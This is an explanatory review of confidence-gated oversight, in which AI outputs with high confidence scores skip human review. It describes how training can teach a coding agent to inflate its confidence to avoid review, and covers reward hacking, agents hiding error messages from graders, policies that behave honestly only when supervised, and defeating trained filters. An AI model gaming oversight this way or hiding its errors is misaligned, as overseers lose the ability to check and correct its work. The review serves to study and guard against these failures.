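# Confidence-gated oversight and models that learn to look certain

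## What is confidence-gated oversight, and what does it assume?

Confidence-gated oversight is a way of checking an AI system's work when nobody has time to check all of it. Each output gets a score that estimates the chance that it is right. High-scoring outputs go straight into use, and low-scoring ones go first to a person or a slower, more reliable process. The idea predates language models. Machine-learning researchers have long studied classifiers that decline to answer doubtful cases (selective prediction) and classifiers that pass such cases to an expert (learning to defer). AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a database) have given the idea a new use because they produce work much faster than people can read it.

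A software company might have a coding agent that reads bug reports and writes a patch for each one, producing 100 patches a day that each take an engineer an hour to check carefully. In machine learning, the trained model is called a policy, a rule that maps each situation (here a bug report and the surrounding code) to an output (a patch). The confidence signal is whatever number the company treats as the probability that a patch is correct. The gate is the rule that uses this number to decide which patches an engineer must check, and the threshold is the confidence level below which a patch goes to the engineer. Review is the engineer's careful check, and we assume for now that the engineer repairs every wrong patch they review. An insurer could use the same scheme for a claims-handling agent, with payouts in place of patches and a claims adjuster in place of the engineer.

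If the threshold is 0.75 and 30 of the day's patches score below it, the company pays for 30 hours of checking instead of 100. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many of the wrong patches are among those 30.

### Where the confidence signal comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each token. None of these numbers is the probability that the finished answer is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the usual substitutes for that probability and tests most of them on one small open model.

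The simplest confidence signal is stated confidence, a percentage that the model is prompted to give along with its answer. This works with any model, but it measures only what the model writes about its answer, and the same process produces both. It can also be very coarse. The tested model gave only eight different values across 10,705 answers, which leaves few places to set a threshold.

The average token probability measures how strongly the model favoured this exact wording over others. For a short factual answer, that is close to what we want. In a long patch, though, most tokens are routine syntax, and their high probabilities can hide the one doubtful line. Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect even in question answering, where the signal got much weaker when the average included the formatting and elaboration around the answer.

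Another approach runs the model several times on the same input and counts how often the answers agree. This measures stability, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score. The compute required grows with the number of runs, which matters little for a trivia question but is a serious problem for an agent that spends fifteen minutes on each patch.

A company with a set of graded outputs can also train a separate estimator to predict whether a new output is right. The estimator may read only the text of the task and the answer, or it may be a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Either way, it measures how closely a new output resembles earlier right ones on the features it has learned. The company can also skip the training and have a second language model judge the output, but this introduces that model's biases.

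### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence. With good calibration, about 80% of the patches scored 0.8 work. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

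A signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are right and every patch gets a score of 0.8. The signal is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, because any threshold either lets all 20 wrong patches through or sends all 100 to the engineer. Now suppose every right patch scores 0.4 and every wrong one scores 0.3. These scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.35 sends the engineer all the wrong patches and none of the right ones.

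Alves and Vermeersch found milder versions of both cases in real data. Their model answered 81% of the questions correctly. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the signal and the actual share of correct answers. The last column gives the share of answers a gate could let through while keeping those answers 95% accurate.

| Signal | Calibration error (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Share let through at 95% accuracy |
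|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy, given for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

For a gate, the four signals rank in the reverse of their calibration order, so the probe moves from worst to best. The stated scores cluster near the model's average accuracy, so their calibration error is low, but they give almost no information about which answers are wrong.

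Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A rescaling curve fitted on graded answers cut the probe's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. AUROC was unchanged because rescaling does not reorder the answers, which is also why it cannot fix a signal that ranks them badly. These figures come from a model with two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and nearly all the questions could be answered from a passage the model was given. They therefore do not show that stated confidence is always this poor. They also make the probe look somewhat better than it is, since the share of answers it could let through at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7% on six datasets outside its training.

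Larger systems do somewhat better than 0.57. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 750 clinical audits to 16 agent systems and gated their verdicts on stated confidence. A typical audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Two systems had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Another system used only five distinct confidence values, and the procedure for choosing a threshold sent all of its cases to review.

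### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold follows from two costs. Let a review cost R, let an error that gets into use cost E, with E larger than R, and let p be the true chance that a patch is right. Accepting the patch unchecked costs nothing if it is right and E if it is wrong, so on average (1 − p) × E. Reviewing it costs R in either case. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when R < (1 − p) × E, which rearranges to

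p < 1 − R/E.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that for a calibrated signal, 1 − R/E is the only threshold that minimises expected loss, where R is the loss from a review and E is the loss from an error. If a review takes one hour and an error wastes four, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A patch at 0.9 then carries an expected loss of 0.4 hours, less than the hour a review would take, so it should go through. At 0.6 the expected loss is 1.6 hours, so the patch should be reviewed. At exactly 0.75 the choice makes no difference. If an error wastes twenty times as long as a review takes, the threshold rises to 0.95.

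The same authors show that a constant bias in the signal wastes resources, and that a larger bias wastes more. Suppose the coding agent's signal runs 0.15 too high. A gate set at 0.75 then lets through patches whose true chance of being right is only 0.60. Each patch at that level loses the company 1.6 hours on average, when reviewing it would have taken one hour.

Perfect review is a generous assumption. If the reviewer repairs only a fraction q of the wrong outputs and never spoils a right one, a review saves q × (1 − p) × E on average, and the threshold drops to 1 − R/(qE). When E is four times R and q is one half, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They show that the rule that calls for help least often, while limiting the share of missed cases, sets its threshold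 on the chance that help would improve the output. A missed case is one where the agent went ahead alone but help would have improved the output. Under this rule, even a very doubtful patch may not be worth sending to an engineer, if the engineer is unlikely to improve it.

That chance may be small. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports an experiment in which the AI alone was right on 68.9% of 1,886 items. Combining its judgments with people's raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and people were right on less than a third of the items the AI got wrong (8.9% of all items). If people repaired errors at that rate for every output, the threshold at a cost ratio of four would fall to about 0.13, and almost no outputs would go to a person. An engineer with a test suite and an hour to spare would probably repair more, but the company would have to test that.

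### What models do when they choose for themselves

Some systems have no separate gate and let the model decide when to ask for help. The main experiment in *Act or Escalate?* tests how models make that choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on yes-or-no predictions drawn from records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a robustness check. The model first made its prediction, then saw it again and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human.

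In most runs the prompt also contained a hint with a stated accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had won approval. The researchers varied the hint to measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. The prompts in these runs gave no costs, so no single threshold was correct. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have moved its effective threshold by 38 percentage points without changing any settings, and neither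 size nor architecture predicted the direction of such shifts.

For runs without the hint, the researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by finding the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of a model and a condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average inferred self-estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

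The researchers then tried to move the models toward the correct rule for a cost ratio of four. Qwen3.5-9B initially chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time. This rate was 63.9% with the cost ratio in the prompt, 61.9% with extended reasoning, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy off the hint and computing the expected cost made its choices almost perfect, even on the film data held out of training.

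That last result is narrower than it looks, because the fine-tuned model had learned to do the previous section's calculation with an accuracy figure supplied in the prompt. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, usually an optimistic one, and at a cost ratio of four its share of correct choices dropped to between 48% and 68%. Coding agents aren't given a reliable estimate of the chance that their patches work.

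### Whether confidence helps depends on the task

The evidence on coding agents is mixed. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a 2026 study of 2,004 decisions, tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three question-answering benchmarks and on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Confidence helped identify which answers needed review on the question-answering benchmarks but was of little use on the bugs. The study is small, and its author trusts the contrast between the two kinds of task more than the exact figures.

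Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much the same with stronger models on 100 harder tasks. They had a second agent, built on the same model, inspect each finished patch and estimate the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate raised Claude's AUROC to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the margin of error is wide. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates removed nearly all the calibration error, but their ranking of working patches above failed ones remained close to chance.

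By contrast, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROC values of about 0.70 to 0.83 for the stated confidence of four models on SWE-bench Verified. The 2,004-decision study found little value in stated confidence on the same benchmark, so the subject matter alone cannot explain the gap. Differences between the models and in how the researchers asked for the number seem more likely explanations. The company in the running example would have to test its own agent's stated confidence on its own bugs, and test it again whenever it changes models.

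### Reviewers who tire

A company with a weak signal could raise the threshold and send more patches to its engineers, but this works only as long as the engineers keep reading carefully. This problem arose early in medicine, with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways such warnings can lose their effect: overload from the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

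Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. In each session, the company replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company ran this study to support replacing such requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Glancing at a permission request also takes much less work than an hour's review. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that the habit is not confined to paid testers. By the formula above, a check that catches 5% of errors is worthwhile only if an error costs more than twenty times as much as the check, even when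 the output is certainly wrong.

Because reviewers tire, the threshold also affects how well they review. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes this in its routing rule by tracking how each case sent to a person adds to their workload and changes their accuracy on later cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a gate with a tiring reviewer on 125 actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the gate escalated 72% of all actions. The reviewer and gate together missed 22% of the dangerous actions at that setting, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. With smaller capacities, the best escalation rate was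 64%. The shape of this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, so the percentages can't be applied to real engineers. The mechanism requires only that attention wears out with use. If it does, every needless escalation makes the reviewer less reliable on the next necessary one, and the scarcer attention is, the more it matters that the gate escalates the right cases.

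### A signal that stays the same

For most of the measurements above, researchers run a finished model, record its outputs and confidence scores, and then work out what a gate would have done with them. Chatrath and colleagues explicitly state the premise that routing happens after the agent has completed its audit, so changing the threshold doesn't change the agent's work, and one set of 12,000 saved runs can be used to test any number of thresholds. This is reasonable for a model whose training is over. It is much less safe when the gate operates during training, or when its results feed into the next round, because a high score then lets an output skip review, and training may come to reward high scores for doing so. The threshold formula, the AUROC values and the estimates of review time all rest on the assumption that a score of 0.9 will mean the same thing after review depends on it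 as it did before.

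## How can training teach a model to look certain?

Suppose the software company keeps training its coding agent with reinforcement learning while the gate is in use. The agent writes a patch, the company assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. If an engineer reviewed the patch, their verdict can set the reward. An unreviewed patch has no verdict, so the company has to use some other number, and that number determines whether training rewards the agent for looking certain.

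The easiest option is to count every unreviewed patch as a success. The toy model below illustrates the consequences with invented numbers.

### What passing the gate is worth

An unreviewed patch earns 1. A reviewed patch earns 1 if it was right as the agent wrote it and 0 if it was wrong, even though the engineer then repairs it. If p is the chance that the patch is right, a reviewed patch earns p on average, so passing the gate gains

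1 − p.

The gain from skipping review is 0.025 for a patch with p = 0.975. For one with p = 0.4 it is 0.6, which is 24 times as large. The incentive to look certain is therefore strongest where the output is most likely to be wrong. It also grows in proportion to the company's average loss from accepting a patch unchecked, which is (1 − p) × E.

Inflated confidence also weakens the reward for good work. Let g be the chance that a certain kind of patch passes the gate. Its average reward is

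g + (1 − g) × p.

If the agent gets better at such patches and p rises by 0.1, the reward rises by (1 − g) × 0.1. The gain is the full 0.1 when every patch goes to review and 0.05 when half of them skip it. When all of them skip review, a patch earns 1 whether or not it works, so improving it earns nothing.

### How training acts on the gain

Training can teach a model to look certain even if the model doesn't know that a gate exists, because the algorithm uses only the outputs and their rewards. Suppose the agent's patches for a single bug have p = 0.4. The agent states 60% confidence on half of its attempts and 90% on the other half, with no difference in the patches themselves. With a threshold of 75%, the attempts marked 60% go to an engineer and earn an average reward of 0.4, while those marked 90% pass and earn 1. The average over all attempts is 0.7. Common training algorithms compare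 each reward with such an average, so they make "90%" more likely and "60%" less likely. The next batch contains more attempts marked 90%, and the shift continues until nearly all of them are.

In the simplest version of such an algorithm, where one adjustable number sets g, the speed of the shift is proportional to g × (1 − g) × (1 − p). Because of the factor (1 − p), confidence rises fastest on the most doubtful patches. Because of the factor g, there is no shift if g is zero, since training can't reinforce a high score that the agent never gives. This is weak protection, because trained language models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

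This is an instance of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift of probability toward outputs that score well on the reward in use while the quality the developers want gets worse. If a gate gives full credit to unreviewed work, unchecked work scores the same as correct work, and a model can learn to look unlikely to need a check much more easily than it can learn to fix a difficult bug.

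Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that such a blind search can produce a policy that behaves honestly only where a supervisor checks it. Their agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either, it can do the job or exploit a flaw in the reward that pays one point more. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent gets a reward of −3. The researchers trained one set of agents with evolution strategies, a method that tries variants of a policy and favours some over others based only on their total reward. All 100 training runs ended with the same policy, which does the job in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task.

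Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action separately, gave a different result. Its agents exploited the flaw in both places, and the supervisor consistently stopped them. Q-learning computes those values as if every chosen action took effect, so the supervisor's overrides don't affect the policy it learns. But a company can't rely on this to protect a gate. The gate in the payoff model changes the patch's reward rather than overriding the patch, and any method that learns from rewards will respond to that change.

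### Inferring the rule and influencing it

A model can also infer the rule that determines which outputs get reviewed, which is different from influencing which outputs the rule selects. An agent may find the threshold in its instructions, the routing settings in the code repository, or a log showing which past patches an engineer opened. The agent with two confidence levels influenced which outputs were reviewed without inferring the rule. Another agent may read that every patch to the payments code goes to an engineer, whatever its score, and so be able to predict the review but not avoid it by raising its score.

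A model can influence its confidence score sooner if it can infer what score it needs. An agent that has read that the threshold is 75% can state 76% on its first attempt. Without that information, training can reinforce high scores only after the agent happens to produce one and is rewarded for it. An agent that can infer the threshold can also raise its score after training has ended, within a single conversation, if earlier training has left it with a general tendency to seek high scores.

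The most direct way for a model to influence a gate is to change the signal the gate uses. If that signal is the model's stated confidence, the model only has to state a higher number. If a second model judges the patch, leaving out a doubtful remark may be enough. Signals that a company trains separately are harder to change, but it can be done. Langlois and Everitt describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent defeated a trained filter on its actions by learning to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a classifier's mistakes.

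The other way is to shift the data that set the threshold. In *LEASH* (2026), a weaker computer-use agent hands hard tasks to a stronger one. The threshold is a quantile of the uncertainty scores on a set of reference tasks, chosen so that the weaker agent hands over a target share of those tasks. If the software company refitted such a threshold on its agent's latest patches, the agent's own scores would move it. Refitting would correct for a constant bias, which is how DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju model a biased signal, because the threshold would rise with the scores and the same patches would go to review. But the gain from passing is 1 − p, so training raises the scores of doubtful patches more than those of sound ones. That changes the ranking of the patches, and refitting a quantile can't restore it.

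A company might instead lower its threshold whenever engineers find few errors just below it. An agent could then lower the threshold by giving sound patches scores slightly below it. Training could favour this if it adds up rewards over many rounds, but not if it rewards each patch on its own, because the benefit goes to later patches.

### What an unreviewed output earns

Giving full credit is only one way to score an unreviewed output that has no verdict. The gain from passing is the average reward of an unreviewed output minus the average reward of a reviewed one. The table gives this gain for several ways of recording rewards, assuming that the reviewer repairs every error. Training favours looking certain when the gain is positive and looking doubtful when it is negative.

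| Reward for an unreviewed output | Gain if a reviewed output earns its grade as first written (p on average) | Gain if the model gets credit for the reviewer's corrections (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit (1) | 1 − p | 0 |
| A reward model's score (m) | m − p | m − 1 |
| The true result, learned later (p on average) | 0 | p − 1 |
| Zero | −p | −1 |

A reward model is a second model that the company trains to predict how people would grade an output. If its score replaces the verdict, the model being trained gains by passing the gate whenever the reward model overrates the patch, that is, whenever m is above p. This can happen even if the reward model is right on average, because training steers towards patches that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues give the example of an authoritative tone, which raises such scores because human graders have regularly approved of it. The same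 tone could also raise the confidence signal, so it would both get a patch through the gate and earn it a high reward.

Human graders who see only part of the work create a similar gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from a grader who sees only the log. An empty log may mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. If graders are not suspicious enough of empty logs, training favours hiding errors. In the paper's experiments, trained agents switched between hiding errors and logging them honestly at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicts.

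They call the general pattern deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, when graders overestimate its results by more on average and its results also look better. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. They prove a result for settings where each situation always looks the same to the grader. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it. Compared with the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Overjustification means getting worse results in order to keep graders from underestimating the policy. An example would be a coding agent that pads a sound patch with needless tests to raise its score.

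The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite danger. Suppose the company rewards the agent whenever the merged patch works, whoever made it work, and learns about failures of unreviewed patches from its users. A reviewed patch then always earns 1, and an unreviewed one earns p on average. Passing the gate loses 1 − p on average, so a patch with p = 0.4 earns 0.6 more on average if it goes to an engineer. The incentive is as large as before but has the opposite sign. Training would now favour looking doubtful, and since every reviewed patch earns 1, it would not reward the agent for getting those patches right. If engineers repair only a fraction q of the errors, the loss from passing shrinks to q × (1 − p). Langlois and Everitt warn about this kind of dependence on a supervisor who steps in during training but will be absent later.

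In two cells of the table, the gain is zero for every output, so the reward gives the model no incentive to change its confidence. In one, every patch earns 1, whether an engineer repaired it or nobody checked it, so the reward can't teach the agent to write better patches either. The other avoids this problem by grading reviewed patches as first written and unreviewed ones by their true result. The company usually can't do this, because it would need to know the true results of patches it chose not to check.

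### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

This situation can be described formally as a monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a monitor, which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees the reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer sees them.

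For the coding agent, let r be the true reward of a patch, c its confidence signal and τ the threshold. The observed reward is

r if c < τ, and ⊥ if c ≥ τ,

where ⊥ means "not observed". The goal is still to maximise the true reward, including the part that stays hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor, one that either shows the true reward or hides it. Full credit for unreviewed patches breaks that assumption by replacing ⊥ with 1. In this framework, then, confidence inflation comes from the way training fills in the blank.

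*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why filling in an unseen reward with a hopeful value is risky. In its example, an agent can walk to a small coin nearby or a large one far away, and it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about everything it hasn't seen never presses the button and keeps taking the small coin, because nothing it observes can correct its estimate. Giving every unchecked patch a reward of 1 makes the same kind of estimate permanent.

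*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compares three other ways to handle unseen rewards. Its simulated plant-watering robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When training counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot asked for monitoring all the time. When training discarded the steps with unseen rewards, the robot asked only while watering. When a reward model estimated the unseen rewards, the robot soon stopped asking and performed best.

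Counting unreviewed patches as zero would likewise teach the coding agent to look doubtful. The gain from going to review would be p, which is largest for the soundest patches, so these would take up the engineers' time. The effect of discarding unreviewed patches from training depends on the average, b, with which the algorithm compares each reward. A reviewed patch gets an average adjustment of p − b and an unreviewed one gets none, so the effective gain from skipping review is b − p. If b is 0.6 across all bugs, training still pushes the agent to look certain about a patch with p = 0.4. If the algorithm compares only attempts at the same bug, b is close to p and this pressure largely disappears.

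The reward model's success also has limits. In a second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room and still watered the plants on the right almost as well. Then the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a penalty that the robot never saw. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although the cacti looked different in its input. When the researchers trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that did well even under the more pessimistic ones, the watering of one unfamiliar plant fell to about a fifth. A reward model trained only on low-confidence patches has the same problem when it scores high-confidence ones.

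Kazemipour and colleagues go further and assume the worst about any reward that remains unseen after enough attempts. This is safe, but it can rule out the best available action. It is also sometimes the only guarantee available, since no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy when some rewards never become visible. An agent that states its own confidence could in principle reveal the reward of any patch by giving a lower number. If the confidence comes from a separate estimator that always scores a certain kind of patch highly, the rewards for that kind stay hidden.

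### When fewer errors found means more errors missed

The company's own records have the same gap. Suppose its agent produces 1,000 patches. The 200 doubtful ones have p = 0.4 and contain 120 errors on average, while the 800 sound ones have p = 0.975 and contain 20. If the signal is honest, engineers review the 200 doubtful patches and catch the 120 errors, and the other 20 get through without review.

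Now suppose that training makes half of the doubtful patches look certain. Engineers review 100 patches and catch 60 errors. The other 60 get through, along with the 20 that already did, so missed errors rise from 20 to 80. The company sees its engineers finding half as many errors in half the time.

It would see the same thing if the agent had really improved. The last column below shows what happens if half the doubtful patches become as good as the sound ones. Rewards follow the payoff model with full credit, and the table assumes one hour per review and four hours per missed error.

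| | Honest signal | Half of the doubtful patches look certain | Half of the doubtful patches become sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches reviewed | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors found | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Total reward in training | 880 | 940 | 940 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 80 | 22.5 |
| Total cost in hours | 280 | 420 | 190 |

The company can observe only the first three rows, where the last two columns are identical. If it assumes that the 900 unreviewed patches still fail at the old rate of 2.5%, it will estimate 22.5 missed errors and conclude that its costs have fallen by a third, even if inflated confidence has raised them by half.

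A threshold that always selects the 200 lowest scores barely helps. If the inflated patches now score above the sound ones, engineers review the 100 patches that still look doubtful and 100 sound ones. They catch 62.5 errors and miss 77.5. They find errors in 31% of the patches they open, down from 60%, and that drop looks like even stronger evidence of progress.

This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender that has no repayment records for the applicants its staff turned down. Without further assumptions, the lender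 can only bound how well a system that approves more applicants would do, by supposing first that everyone turned down would repay and then that they would all default. In the patch example, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 800 missed errors with the honest signal and 0 to 900 after inflation. Looking certain therefore adds missed errors and widens the range of error counts that the company can't rule out.

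Retraining the confidence estimator on reviewed patches may make matters worse. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of failure in models that look for blocked heart arteries in electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, which they tend to order for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease among tested patients, and a model trained on them learns a link that doesn't hold for everyone else. Three models had AUROC values of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, among untested patients. The study had to use a different outcome for the untested group (serious cardiac events within 30 days), so the size of the drop is uncertain. An estimator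 for patches could fail in the same way if engineers reviewed high-scoring patches only after a customer complained, because nearly all the high-scoring patches they reviewed would be bad.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that together allow an exact answer instead of such bounds. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether anyone observes the outcome must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. A strict gate meets the first condition because the score alone decides which patches go to review, but it fails the second because patches above the threshold are never reviewed. More data from the same gate won't change that, but reviewing some high-scoring patches at random would.

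## Does training make language models overconfident, and can the reward prevent it?

The coding agent in the toy model learned to look certain because the company gave unreviewed patches full credit. Most training has no gate and gives no such credit, yet it often produces overconfident models. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it does nothing to keep stated confidence accurate. Developers can fix this by also rewarding accurate confidence. Several experiments show large gains from this when every answer is graded, but people use gates because they can't grade every answer.

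### What ordinary training does to confidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so pretraining favours calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and cites OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

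Reinforcement learning often uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance gets 0. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Public benchmarks create the same incentive for developers. Nine of the ten they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, and the other gives some credit for "I don't know".

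The group's later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5 got 49% right. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, its average score was 0.05, because it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised the score to 0.18. When the prompt stated rules equivalent to deducting three or nine points per error, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

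In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how a correctness-only reward affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs of supporting text. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a well-calibrated model would often be unsure. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37.

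Calibration error fell to 0.37 only because more of the answers were right. The trained model's error rate was also 0.37. The two numbers would match if the model claimed 100% confidence in nearly every answer, and its other scores fit that explanation, including AUROC, which fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the level of chance. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The researchers asked this model for a confidence figure only after training, so the reward had neither favoured nor penalised a high one.

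Rewarding a model for sounding certain barely changed its calibration in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026). During training, Qwen3-8B earned one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and up to half a point more for using words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). After a standard correction fitted on held-out questions, the error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original.

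This result doesn't show that such rewards are harmless. The training was short, and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, although the reward applied to the wording. A gate that used stated confidence could have performed worse, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Confidence affects what models do

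The percentage a model states could be unrelated to whatever determines its behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use an internal confidence signal to decide whether to answer. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the rescaled probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

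To test whether the confidence signal affects abstention, the researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy among answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the same two extremes, so the large increase in answers did not come from greater knowledge.

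A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to changed confidence in the options and 26% to a changed rule for turning confidence into a choice. These two effects are hard to separate fully, because the researchers had sorted the questions by how far confidence in the best answer exceeded confidence in abstaining. The added activation pattern may therefore partly encode a preference for answering. Still, the experiment is good evidence that models act on something like confidence. When a model decides for itself whether to ask for help, training that raises this internal signal could make it ask less often, even if its instructions stay the same.

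Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence improved predictions of abstention beyond what option probabilities alone allowed, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both measures seem to capture only part of a richer internal state. Training could therefore distort the measure that the gate uses while better information remains inside the model.

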